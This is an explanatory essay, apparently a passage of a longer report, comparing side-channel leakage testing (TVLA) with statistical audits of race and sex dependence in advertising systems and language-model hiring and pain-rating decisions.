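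The second data set reduces statistical power because the laboratory has to split its traces in two and detect the leak in both halves. With 100,000 traces in total, a single test at TVLA's false positive rate has a 97% chance of detecting a leak of size 0.04 at a given point. Splitting the traces and requiring detection in both halves lowers the chance to 27%.

The Bonferroni correction lets the laboratory use all its traces in one test instead of splitting them between two data sets. Whitnall and Oswald found that this was often better, so they recommend dropping the second data set. Of the methods they compared on long traces, only the correction kept false positives acceptably rare when α was 0.05. At TVLA's stricter rate, repeating the test also kept them rare, but the correction gave more power in the example with 1,400 points. Bronchain and colleagues similarly found that repeating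 the test was no better than running it once with twice as many traces.

Repetition is sometimes more likely than the correction to find a leak. This was the case with 10,000 traces and α at 0.05, though repetition would also have failed most sound devices. It can also be the case when a very long trace contains only a few leaks, because the correction becomes stricter as the trace gets longer, while the chance that repetition detects a given leak stays the same. In the example with 30 leaks, repetition became more likely to find a leak when the trace reached about 10 million points, although the correction still found at least one more than 99.9% of the time.

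The number of leaks also affects how many traces a laboratory needs. Whitnall and Oswald considered software traces of 100,000 points with leaks of size 0.04, a Bonferroni correction and a family-wise error rate of 5%. They estimated that 25,000 traces would be enough if 100 points leaked, but that it would take 110,000 if only one did. The tester seldom knows which case applies, so Whitnall and Oswald would prefer to explore first, then use the results to choose a smaller set of tests.

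Work on revising the standard moved towards choosing an effect size first. Saarinen describes a 2021 working draft that set the effect size to detect at 0.04 for level 3 and 0.01 for level 4. The number of traces and the threshold then followed from these sizes and the acceptable error rates, with a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. By the formula above, detecting an effect of 0.01 at a single point with 5% error rates takes about 520,000 traces before the correction. The final 2024 edition may differ from the draft.

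### Why Standaert warns against using TVLA alone

Whitnall and Oswald argue that attacks should usually need less data than detection, because an attacker targets one weakness with a method designed for it, whereas TVLA tests for any weakness at all. So even if TVLA finds nothing in a million traces, an attacker could still find the key with fewer.

Standaert (2017), in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, gives an extreme example. It uses a form of masking that splits a secret bit into several random bits, called shares, whose XOR equals the secret. With four shares, an even number of 1s means the secret is 0 and an odd number means it is 1. Suppose the chip processes all four shares at once and its power use depends on how many of them are 1s:

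- If the secret is 0, there are zero, two or four 1s. The average is two.
- If the secret is 1, there are one or three 1s. The average is also two.

A t-test on the raw traces detects no leakage because the averages are the same. But if there is little noise, an attacker can tell from a single trace whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and so learn the secret.

The laboratory can make the difference visible by transforming the measurements first. In this example, it has to subtract the average from each measurement and raise the result to the fourth power. Standaert's 2018 slides of the same title show that the test then detects the leak, but that detection gets much harder as the number of shares increases. A designer could therefore add shares and make the chip look safer under TVLA, while the attack would still need only one trace.

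The example depends on low noise. Masking protects a chip only if its measurements are noisy enough, and the t-test doesn't check this. Standaert therefore recommends measuring the noise separately and using the t-test for the narrower purpose of finding the simplest transformation that reveals a dependence on the secret. Standaert mainly objects to treating a clean result as proof of safety, and considers the test's limits less serious when it finds a leak.

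### The case for a cheap, broad first screen

TVLA's designers did not present it as proof of security. Goodwill and colleagues wrote that no standardised testing programme could guarantee resistance to all attacks. They wanted a repeatable test for devices that need moderate security, and aimed for one that took at most six hours and did not need an exceptionally skilled operator. Jun and Rohatgi (2013) emphasised the low cost, the large classes of leaks that the fixed-versus-random test can catch, and the feedback that a failed test gives a device's designers.

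The exact threshold matters little for the devices that a screen like TVLA catches best. The unprotected smart card and FPGA from 2011 would have failed even with a threshold of 20. Whitnall and Oswald acknowledge that TVLA was meant to cover many kinds of leak rather than to use as few traces as possible. Saarinen describes the standard based on TVLA as a lowest common denominator for side-channel security.

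A stricter statistical procedure also wouldn't help a laboratory that can't find the signal. To make the signal easier to find, Goodwill (2017) suggests in *Avoiding Falsely Passing a Device in TVLA Testing* that vendors supply schematics and a trigger signal.

The case for using the test as a first screen is a good answer to Standaert, who also regards leak detection as a useful first step. It is a weaker answer to Whitnall and Oswald, because even a first screen can miss leaks that matter, and the 4.5 threshold alone does not show how large a leak the test could have missed. Whitnall and Oswald also want laboratories to collect more traces than the 2016 standard required. The introduction to ISO/IEC (2024), however, states that beyond a certain number of traces the level of assurance does not increase much.

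Which view is right depends partly on the attacker. Collecting 52 million traces makes little sense if the likely attacker can record only a few thousand, but an attacker who can record 500 million may be able to exploit leaks that a small evaluation would almost certainly miss. Whitnall and Oswald therefore ask evaluators to justify their chosen error rates and report the smallest effect their test could have detected.

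## Can dependence on race or sex be treated as an information leak?

Dependence on race or sex fits the standard definition of an information leak. An auditor can therefore look for it with an ordinary randomised experiment, although no experiment from outside the system can prove that a leak exists or that none does. The definition also covers dependence that most people would accept, such as a drug dose that depends on sex, so finding a leak does not show that a system is unfair.

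### Noninterference in a loan system

Security researchers divide a program's inputs into sensitive and ordinary ones. A program has noninterference if changing the sensitive inputs never changes what an untrusted observer sees. The computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced this property in 1982 for computers with several users, some of whom should not learn what the others entered.

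Suppose a lender's program takes an applicant's sex and credit score, a whole number from 1 to 10, and either approves or refuses a loan. Sex is the sensitive input and approval is the observed output. Write P(g, u) for the decision on an applicant of sex g with score u. The program has noninterference if, for every score u,

P(woman, u) = P(man, u)

If men need a score of 7 to get a loan and women need 8, the program breaks this rule. Men and women get the same decision at nine of the ten scores, but a man with a score of 7 gets a loan and a woman with the same score does not, and one such pair is enough to break the rule.

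Many systems, including most chatbots, can give different answers to the same input. For these, the probabilistic form of noninterference compares the probabilities of answers instead of single answers. If the lender approves 60% of women and 60% of men with a score of 7, sex makes no difference at that score, even though the lender may refuse a particular woman and approve a particular man. If the rates are 55% and 60%, the system has interference. An auditor needs many applications to tell whether the rates differ.

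### Why a leak is a causal effect

In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) connected this definition to the way scientists test for causes. They wanted to find out how companies such as Google use data about website visitors. Earlier methods for finding information leaks mostly assumed that the analyst could read or run the program, which outsiders can't do with Google's.

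They started from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition of a causal effect. For a given credit score, sex has an effect on approval if setting sex to one value and then to another changes the probability of approval. Their Theorem 3 states that a system has probabilistic interference if and only if the sensitive input has such an effect for at least one fixed setting of the ordinary inputs. In the loan example, that setting is a score of 7. The theorem also covers systems that remember earlier inputs, because it applies to the whole sequence of inputs and outputs.

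Both definitions change one input and hold the others fixed. The practical benefit comes from Corollary 1, which states that a test for independence of two variables in a scientific experiment is also a test of noninterference. The auditor can randomly assign a sex to each application, keep everything else the same, and check whether approval is independent of sex, just as a researcher would test whether a drug affects survival in mice. Random assignment also keeps a change in lending policy during the test from being mistaken for an effect of sex, much as interleaving deals with drift in TVLA.

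Holding the other inputs fixed can be hard. Google's choice of advertisements depends on advertisers' bids, which an outsider can't see or control. Tschantz and colleagues therefore treat Google and its advertisers as a single system. A positive result then shows that this system uses the sensitive input, but not which company is responsible.

### Why outsiders cannot prove a leak or its absence

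Suppose an auditor sends the lender an application from a woman and gets a refusal, then sends an otherwise identical application from a man and gets an approval. These two results don't prove that the decision depends on sex, because a system that ignores its inputs, refusing the first application and approving the second, would have given the same answers.

Tschantz and colleagues generalize this result. If an auditor reports interference, a system that always gives the same answers regardless of its inputs would have produced the same record. That system has noninterference, so the auditor's method would be wrong about it. If the auditor instead reports noninterference, some other system would have given the same answers to the applications the auditor sent, but a different answer if one of them had listed the other sex. No method that relies only on inputs and outputs can therefore guarantee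 that either verdict is correct.

The result applies to systems that the analyst can't return to an earlier state. If an auditor could restart a lender's program, and the program involved no randomness, getting a different answer from the same starting point after changing only race or sex would prove interference. Proving noninterference this way would still require trying every combination of inputs.

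An analyst who has the code can sometimes prove that an output does not depend on a protected attribute. In *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, Teuber and Beckert (2023) examined the German government's program for calculating wage tax. The program asks for a person's religion because it also calculates church tax, so a programming error could have let religion affect the wage tax too. Testing every combination of inputs is impossible because there are 35 of them, and 21 can be any whole number. Teuber and Beckert instead used a tool that traces how information moves through the code, and proved that religion did not affect the wage tax in any version from 2015 to 2023. A program can therefore read a protected attribute and still have noninterference, as long as the attribute does not change the output in question.

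The wage tax program has about 1,500 lines of ordinary code. In 2023, Teuber and Beckert still described applying this kind of analysis to machine learning systems as future work. Auditors of deployed models therefore usually have only statistical evidence. As with TVLA, this evidence can count against noninterference but can't confirm it. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that showing noninterference scientifically would require a theory of how the system works and a proof within that theory.

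### Names and advertisements about arrests

A Google search for "Latanya Sweeney" once brought up an advertisement titled "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?", although the company that placed it had no arrest record under that name. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Sweeney investigated whether such advertisements appeared more often for names associated with Black people. She collected 2,184 full names of real people whose first names earlier research had found to be much more common among either Black or White babies. In autumn 2012 she searched for each name on Google and on the Reuters website, where Google also supplied advertisements.

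The company behind the advertisement, Instant Checkmate, sells public records and advertised more than any of its competitors. Some of its advertisements were neutral and others suggested that the person had been arrested:

| Website | Black-associated names: share suggesting an arrest | White-associated names: share suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 291 of 488 (60%) | 308 of 638 (48%) |
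| Google | 335 of 366 (92%) | 53 of 66 (80%) |

Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001 for Reuters and p < 0.01 for Google). The advertisements appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for the name. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same text for groups of surnames, regardless of first name, so the source of the difference remained unclear.

Tschantz and colleagues recast this study as an information flow experiment. Each search in a fresh browser is a separate unit, like a mouse in a drug trial. The treatment is a first name associated with Black or White people. The response is 1 if an Instant Checkmate advertisement contains the word "arrest", −1 if one appears without the word, and 0 if none appears. If the response depends on the treatment, information about the name has flowed into the choice of advertisement.

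Their version also shows two gaps in Sweeney's evidence. She did not explain how she chose the order of the searches, so changes in Google's behaviour over the month could have affected one group of names more than the other. Tschantz and colleagues had no particular reason to think this happened, and assumed for their analysis that the order was random. Sweeney's statistical test also assumes that the searches do not influence one another, which Tschantz and colleagues consider unlikely.

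### Gender and advertisements for highly paid jobs

Sweeney had to notice the word "arrest" before she could test for it. Three of the researchers behind the 2014 theory then built AdFisher, which searches for differences without anyone specifying them in advance. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) used it to test whether Google's advertisements depended on a user's gender.

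In May 2014, AdFisher ran 1,000 simulated users in 100 blocks of ten. Within each block, it randomly set half the users to male and half to female on Google's Ad Settings page. All of them visited the 100 most popular websites about employment, then collected ads from the Times of India news site. The blocks ran at different times, but the analysis compared only users in the same block, so changes in the ads over time could not produce a false difference.

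AdFisher used the results from 900 of the simulated users to train a classifier, a program that predicts a user's gender from the advertisements shown, then tested it on the other 100. If gender had made no difference to the advertisements, the classifier would have been right about half the time, but it was right 93% of the time. The p-value was below 0.00005 after correction for the five gender experiments.

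The advertisements that best identified male users came from a career coaching service for executive jobs paying "$200k+". Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

The other four gender experiments found no significant difference, and their classifiers were right between 48% and 57% of the time. One of the four repeated the May experiment in July, when the coaching service's advertisements appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to male users, but that was too few for a significant result. The May finding is strong evidence of a leak at that time, but it depended heavily on one advertiser and does not show how common such leaks were.

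AdFisher's classifier is like TVLA's fixed-versus-random test in that neither requires the tester to choose a suspicious value in advance. Sweeney's search for one word is closer to a specific test. The classifier can show which advertisements differed, whereas a failed fixed-versus-random test does not identify the leaking value.

Datta and colleagues could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or an interaction between them was responsible. An algorithm might have learned that men clicked on the coaching advertisements more often. The researchers considered the result unjust because it could widen the gender pay gap, but presented this as their own moral judgement, not an experimental finding.

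### Measuring a leak in bits

Security researchers also measure how much information leaks. In *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023) apply this measurement to individual decisions. They take one person's details, try every combination of protected attributes, and group the combinations that produce nearly the same output. The more the output reveals about which combination went in, the more protected information the model has used.

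Their example has two sexes, two races and four age bands, which makes 16 combinations. Identifying one of 16 equally likely combinations takes log₂ 16, or 4 bits, so 4 bits is the most that can leak. They consider four people and calculate the leak in two ways:

| Person | How the 16 outputs divide into groups | Leak (Shannon entropy) | Leak (min-entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One group of 16 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
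| B | 16 groups of 1 | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| C | Four groups of 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| D | Groups of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 | 1.875 bits | 2.3 bits |

Shannon entropy measures average uncertainty. For D, the combination has a one-in-two chance of being in the group of 8, where 3 bits of uncertainty remain, a one-in-four chance of being in the group of 4, where 2 bits remain, and so on. The average remaining uncertainty is 2.125 bits, so the output reveals 4 − 2.125 = 1.875 bits. The min-entropy figure depends only on the number of groups, and for D it is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

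The two measures differ on whether C or D is treated worse. Monjezi and colleagues suggest that developers might prioritize D because the discrimination there is more complex.

They also tested a neural network trained on US census income data, where the protected attributes carried 5.3 bits in total. An hour-long search for cases with strong dependence found leaks of 4.05 bits by min-entropy and 2.64 bits by Shannon entropy. Because the search targeted the worst cases, these figures do not describe how the network treats a typical person.

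Measuring leakage in bits also doesn't show who is disadvantaged or by how much. If a model scores a person 0.1 as a woman and 0.9 as a man, it leaks one bit about sex. It also leaks one bit if the scores are 0.50 and 0.55, as long as the analyst counts those as different outputs.

Teuber and Beckert found another problem with using a security measure unchanged. One common measure is the chance that an attacker who sees the output can guess the secret in one try. Suppose 98% of applicants belong to one group, and a lender approves 90% of that group and nobody else. Whatever the decision, the attacker's best guess is that the applicant belongs to the majority. That guess is right 98% of the time, the same as without seeing the decision, so the measure does not detect the discrimination.

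Their solution is to calculate the measure as if all groups were the same size. For yes-or-no decisions, this leads to a quantity they call fairness spread:

S = Σᵤ Pr(u) × (highest approval rate at u − lowest approval rate at u)

Here u stands for the ordinary inputs, such as the credit score, and the two rates are for the most and least favoured groups with the same u. A spread of 0 means the outcome never depends on the group, and a spread of 1 means the group always decides the outcome.

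They illustrate this with ten age groups and ten equally common credit scores. A program that uses only the score has a spread of 0, and one that uses only age has a spread of 1. A third program requires a score of 6 from younger applicants and 8 from older ones. Age matters only at scores of 6 and 7, which 20% of people have, so the spread is 0.2. If 30% of people had those scores, it would be 0.3.

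### Legitimate dependence

The main objection to treating dependence as a leak is that strict noninterference rules out even justified dependence. A system that recommends drug doses may have to account for sex because some drugs affect men and women differently. Datta and colleagues also note that many people would be comfortable with men and women seeing different clothing advertisements.

Security has similar exceptions. Teuber and Beckert point out that even a good password checker reveals something about the password, because it has to tell the user whether a guess was right. TVLA ignores the beginning and end of an encryption, where the chip may have to handle data that differ between the groups. Engineers can usually say exactly what a chip needs to reveal, but people disagree about when a lender may consider age.

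One reply is to leave that decision to a person. *FairTest* (2015) describes a tool that lists strong associations between protected attributes and an application's outputs. A developer then decides which are bugs and which are acceptable under the company's policies. This keeps the measurement separate from the judgement, but it gives the company under examination a lot of discretion.

Another reply is to write the exceptions into the definition. Teuber and Beckert originally proposed dividing applicants into categories and requiring equal treatment only within each category. For example, a lender could require higher scores from people close to retirement, who have less time to repay. They claimed the rule would guarantee equal approval rates for different groups within a category, but withdrew the claim after Marco Favier found a counterexample.

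In the counterexample, people fall into two categories. The first contains people from group A with a good record and people from group B with a bad one. The second contains people from A with a bad record and people from B with a good one. The program gives loans to everyone from A and refuses everyone from B. It still satisfies the proposed rule, because neither category contains two people with the same record from different groups.

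### Proxies

A system can also discriminate without receiving the protected attribute. Monjezi and colleagues give the example of race and ZIP code, the US postal code. If people of different races tend to live in different areas, a model that uses the ZIP code can treat them differently. An audit that changes only the stated race would still find noninterference.

Teuber and Beckert reply that the analysis can include a protected attribute's effects on other inputs. They describe these effects in a causal model and treat that causal model and the decision program as one larger program. Changing the group then also changes the ZIP code and anything that depends on it.

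This can reverse a verdict. In one of their examples, older people live in areas that give them higher credit scores. The spread for the program that uses only the score rises from 0 to 0.27. The program that requires a higher score from older people has a spread of 0.23, because its stricter rule partly cancels their advantage.

In another example, a car insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more but can't observe aggression, so it uses engine power, which depends on both aggression and gender. A rule based only on engine power has a spread of 0.36, while one that also uses gender has a spread of 0 because it can correct for the part of engine power that comes from gender. Removing gender from the rule would therefore make the insurer less fair by the chosen measure.

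The method can also exempt a proxy that people consider legitimate. A lender might argue that location matters because the applicant's house secures the loan. If the analysis holds the ZIP code fixed, the score-only program's spread returns to 0, while the other program's spread is 0.19.

All of these results depend on the causal model. Teuber and Beckert made theirs up as an illustration and do not claim that the effects exist. For a real lender, an auditor would have to find out how age affects where people live and how location affects their scores, and the lender could dispute each step. Teuber and Beckert recommend publishing these assumptions along with any claim that a program is fair.

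### Has anyone applied TVLA to protected attributes?

Two searches of arXiv in December 2026 found no paper that applies TVLA to protected attributes. Such work may exist elsewhere, since the searches covered only arXiv. Some recent audits have a similar purpose but use other statistics.

*VIBE* (2026) tests whether AI models' responses to recorded speech depend on the speaker's gender or accent when the content of the recordings is the same. Its null hypothesis is that the speaker's group and the generated content are independent, so this is the kind of test that Corollary 1 describes. The match is not exact, because researchers cannot randomly assign a gender to a speaker, and voices differ in other ways too.

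*Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026) examines language models that answer questions from library users. Like AdFisher, it trains classifiers to guess the user's group from the reply. If a classifier does significantly better or worse than chance, a further analysis of 2,500 replies identifies the words that reveal the group. The audit left users' names in the replies, so a classifier could sometimes guess a user's sex from the greeting alone, even if the help was equally good. The paper calls its method "a necessary first screen for demographic bias, not a sufficient test of equitable service".

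## What corresponds to fixed and random inputs in a bias audit?

TVLA measures something that should not depend on the input. A well-protected chip uses the same power on average whatever data it encrypts. But an AI model's answer should depend on its input, because a hiring model that gives the same answer about every candidate is useless.

A literal fixed-versus-random test of a model's answers would therefore fail any useful model and pass one that answered "yes" for everyone. In the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "yes" for 46% of the candidate profiles. Suppose an auditor gave it one profile 1,000 times, and 1,000 other profiles once each. If the answer to the repeated profile was always "yes", the two rates would be 100% and about 46%, and t would be about 34. If it was always "no", t would be about -29. Both values are far beyond TVLA's threshold,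 but they show only that the model distinguishes between candidates.

TVLA avoids a milder version of this problem by counting only leakage from the middle of the encryption. An auditor can't exclude the model's answer in the same way, because the audit tests that answer. Auditors instead choose inputs that present the same case and differ only in the signal of the protected attribute.

### Two fixed inputs instead of one

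A paired audit is a little like a specific test, which sorts traces by the value of one chosen quantity, except that the audit keeps everything else the same. A specific test lets everything else vary at random and relies on averaging to cancel out the effects.

The fixed-versus-fixed test, a variant of TVLA that compares traces from two fixed inputs, is a closer match. Engineers use it because it can find leaks with fewer traces. Suppose again that a chip uses more power when a byte contains more 1s. Random bytes contain four 1s on average, so a fixed byte with no 1s differs from that average by four. Two fixed bytes, one with no 1s and one with eight, differ by eight. Random inputs also add noise, because the number of 1s changes from one trace to the next. In experiments on a software and a hardware version of AES, the fixed-versus-fixed test found leaks with about a fifth as many traces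 as the fixed-versus-random test. A chip that passed a fixed-versus-random test with a million traces might therefore fail a fixed-versus-fixed test with 200,000.

A fixed-versus-fixed test can miss a leak at a given moment if both inputs happen to produce the same power use then. A long trace makes up for this, since the two inputs' power use will probably differ at some other moment. An auditor who gets a single "yes" or "no" for each application doesn't have thousands of time points, so the auditor has to use many cases and many names instead. The experiment by Gao and colleagues is in effect 24,024 fixed-versus-fixed comparisons, with one measurement on each side.

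### The hiring experiment in detail

Gao and colleagues based their design on correspondence audits, in which researchers send fictitious applications to real employers. In one, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Employers called back candidates with distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often. Gao and colleagues followed this design as closely as they could, but replaced the employer with a language model.

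They used 6,006 postings for entry-level jobs in the US and built four pairs of profiles for each. For every pair, they drew a Black and a White name at random from lists that earlier field experiments had used. In the prompt, they told the model to act as a hiring manager, gave it the company, job title, location and date of the posting, followed by one profile, and asked for a "yes" or a "no". They did not describe the job's duties, so the model had less information than a real recruiter would.

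The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. The model then picks the most likely word each time, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management*, an audit by Young and Matthews, cites research in which some models still changed their answers between identical runs. But most of the differences within pairs should come from the names.

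The fourteen models came from eight providers and were released between May 2023 and April 2026. The oldest was GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini, so its results may not apply with reasoning on.

### McNemar's test

Gao and colleagues analysed the answers with McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data. The test uses only the discordant pairs, in which one candidate gets a "yes" and the other a "no", because pairs with matching answers give no sign that the model prefers either name.

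For GPT-3.5-turbo, 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs got matching answers, which leaves 1,396 discordant pairs. If the model had no overall preference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either candidate, so about 698 would go each way. Instead, 953 favoured the White-named candidate and 443 favoured the Black-named one.

The test statistic measures how uneven the split is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

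Here b and c are the numbers of discordant pairs in each direction. The −1 is a small correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, b − c is 510, so χ² is 509²/1,396, or about 186. Without a real preference, χ² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a result of 186 is overwhelming evidence of one. (Its square root, about 13.6, is on roughly the same scale as TVLA's t.)

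The size of the gap is the difference between b and c divided by the number of all pairs. Here that is 510/24,024, which gives the 2.12 percentage points that Gao and colleagues report. Two models can have the same gap but different values of χ². DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B both favoured Black names in 249 more pairs than they favoured White names, a gap of 1.04 points. But DeepSeek had 2,219 discordant pairs and Qwen had 1,335. An excess of 249 is more likely to occur by chance among 2,219 pairs than among 1,335, so χ² is about 28 for DeepSeek and 46 for Qwen.

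### Results for the later models

The table lists the models by the size and direction of their gap. The values of χ² follow from the published counts.

| Model | "Yes" rate | Only White-named candidate got "yes" | Only Black-named candidate got "yes" | Gap in favour of White names (points) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 185.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 0.6 |
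| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | 1.6 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | 3.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | 4.1 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 23.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 46.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | 28.3 |
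| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | 46.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 104.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 143.1 |

Seven models significantly favoured Black names after a Bonferroni correction for the fourteen models. Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast did so only before the correction, and the other four later models had no significant gap. These conclusions hold when the analysis accounts for four pairs sharing each posting.

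The researchers also compared male and female names in thirteen of the models, with 48,048 pairs for each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve models significantly favoured women, and two had no significant gap. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, 5.80 points in favour of women, but no significant gap by race. An audit that finds no dependence on one attribute therefore can't replace an audit of another.

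Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from changes in post-training, when developers adjust the behavior of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The panel also contains only one model from 2023, so the results are much better evidence about these fourteen models than about a trend across generations.

GPT-5.4-mini had a small average gap even though its answer changed with the name in 1,775 pairs, more than for GPT-3.5-turbo, because the changes were almost equally common in both directions. McNemar's test only compares how common the two directions are. Under the strict definition of noninterference, even one such pair would be a violation if the name alone caused the change.

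These changes may also have little to do with race. Some candidates are probably near the borderline, where any small change to the prompt could change the answer. The experiment had no pairs with two White names or two Black names, so it does not show how often swapping names within the same group would also change the answer.

### Why pairing helps

In most audits, the cases differ far more than the groups do. When Young and Matthews asked four models to rate patients' pain, the clinical case accounted for 86% to 100% of the variation in the ratings. A model should respond to the case, but in a test for bias this variation is noise that can easily hide a small effect of race.

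Pairing removes it by subtraction. If A and B are the answers to the two versions of a case, the variance of their difference (the square of its standard deviation) is:

variance(A − B) = variance(A) + variance(B) − 2 × covariance(A, B)

The covariance measures how much the two answers rise and fall together. It is zero for unrelated cases, so the variances add. Two versions of the same case usually have a large covariance, because a strong candidate tends to get a "yes" under either name, so most of the variance cancels.

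For example, GPT-4o-mini's gap was only 0.61 points. With paired profiles, the standard error was about 0.13 points and t was about 4.8. If Gao and colleagues had instead given White names to 24,024 profiles and Black names to another 24,024 unrelated ones, the standard error would have been about 0.46 points and t about 1.3, which is not significant. An unpaired experiment would have needed about thirteen times as many profiles to be as precise.

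Engineers have used pairing in TVLA too. Ding, Chen and Eisenbarth (2016), in *Simpler, Faster, and More Robust T-Test Based Leakage Detection*, proposed replacing Welch's t-test with a paired t-test. The laboratory matches each trace in one group with a trace in the other, subtracts one from the other, and calculates:

t = mean(D) / (s_D / √n)

D is the difference within a pair, s_D is the standard deviation of these differences, and n is the number of pairs.

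Pairing traces helps remove environmental noise such as drift. Interleaving the two groups keeps drift from creating a false difference between their averages, but drift still increases the spread within each group, which lowers t and makes real leaks harder to detect. If the laboratory records the two traces in a pair at about the same time, drift affects both almost equally, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it.

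Ding, Chen and Eisenbarth also adapted the tests that look for leaks in the spread of the measurements. These tests subtract an average from each measurement, and the adapted version uses a moving average of nearby traces so that the average follows the drift. On simulated data and physical measurements, the new tests were robust to environmental noise. In a student project, *Test Vector Leakage Assessment Development*, Valme (2016) built a tool with both the basic and the matched-pairs versions and reported that it could handle moderate to severe noise.

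Pairing removes different sources of variation in TVLA and in hiring tests. The traces in a TVLA pair are recorded in the same surroundings but come from different inputs, while the profiles in a hiring pair have almost the same content.

Young and Matthews tried to pair content and noise. They ran their models at a temperature of 0.7, so the answers were partly random, and gave both versions of a case the same seed, the number that starts the random process. In principle, both versions then get the same random choices. Sharing a seed helped with most models that answered without reasoning, especially those running on the researchers' own computers. But it made no difference for 11 of the 22 set-ups that accepted a seed, including all those with reasoning switched on or set to high effort. Pairing on the case is more dependable because the auditor writes both versions.

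### A name is only a signal of race

An engineer can set a register, a small store inside a chip, to an exact value, but an auditor can only signal a candidate's race. A distinctively Black name may also suggest a poorer family or a particular generation. Gao and colleagues partly addressed this by giving both candidates in a pair the same age and education, but the names could still suggest different social classes, so the experiment strictly measures the effect of the names rather than the effect of race alone.

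An auditor could instead state the patient's or candidate's race outright. This removes the ambiguity, but developers train many models to be careful about protected attributes, and a label such as "Black woman" might trigger that caution when a name would not. Young and Matthews cite an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals for the same group changed the models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped. The apparent bias could differ in size and even direction depending on the signal.

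Young and Matthews therefore used both labels and names. They wrote six cases of acute pain, such as a broken leg and a migraine, and presented each one with eight identities, covering four races and two sexes. They compared the other seven identities with the White man. The cases first included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time. An answer that only repeats the input can't reveal a bias, so the researchers removed the rating and reran the experiment.

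They then extended it to 17 models, run in 24 configurations, and added 50 cases written by a clinician. They tested whether the models' pain ratings, offers of opioids (strong painkillers) and offers of high opioid doses differed between patients. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after a correction across the whole study. When they corrected only within each configuration and outcome, six differences remained significant. All six were higher pain ratings or more frequent offers of opioids for Black patients, and all came from prompts that stated the patient's race.

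Cautious responses to labels might explain that pattern, but the evidence is thin. In one DeepSeek configuration, Black men's pain ratings were 0.147 points higher than White men's with labels and 0.140 points higher with names, on a scale of 0 to 10. Only the first difference was significant after the correction, though the two are almost the same size.

Failing to detect a difference is also more informative for some outcomes than for others. On the clinician's cases, the results ruled out differences in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point. They did not rule out differences of up to about 16 percentage points in opioid offers, which would matter a great deal to patients.

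The smaller experiment also shows why one name per group isn't enough. It used two names for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. The model gemma3 rated the other patients' pain 0.133 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the audit would have suggested that the model rated White men's pain lower than everyone else's. Similarly, a TVLA result can change with the choice of fixed input. For the clinician's cases, Young and Matthews used ten names for each combination of race and sex.

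### Changing several attributes at once

Names and labels are short, so the auditor can see exactly what differs between two versions of a case. This is harder when a language model rewrites the whole document. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind for software that ranks job applicants. Most of the researchers work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

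In this method, a language model first writes résumés without a name, age or other sign of identity. It then writes versions that add such signs but should keep the same qualifications. A second model scores how closely each résumé matches a job description, and the software ranks the candidates by score.

Some of the candidates are qualified for the job and some aren't. Including both is useful because a ranking system can discriminate by promoting unqualified people from a favoured group, as well as by demoting qualified people from another. An audit that included only qualified candidates would miss the first kind of discrimination.

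The researchers illustrate the method with five jobs, 100 candidates for each job, a baseline version and nine variants. They applied nine measures to all ten versions. Of the 90 results, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed. Three of the four concerned the general quality of the ranking, and one of these came from the baseline, so it was not a sign of bias. The fourth came from a variant in which candidates moved by an average of 5.3 places in a list of 100.

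That variant described an older woman with a disability, while the baseline described a young man without one. If the change in rank is real, it could come from her sex, age, disability or some combination. The paper says that each variant changes one attribute, but every variant in this example changes two to four. A laboratory would have the same problem if it sorted its traces by several bits at once and then tried to identify which one was leaking. Effects in opposite directions could also cancel out, so a pass does not rule out effects from individual attributes.

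Another weakness of the ranking step is that the software ranks the candidates in each variant only against others in the same variant. If the scoring model took the same number of points off every woman, the order among the women would not change, and only one of the nine measures, the direct comparison of scores, would detect the penalty. In a real shortlist, men and women compete with one another, so the penalty would lower women's ranks.

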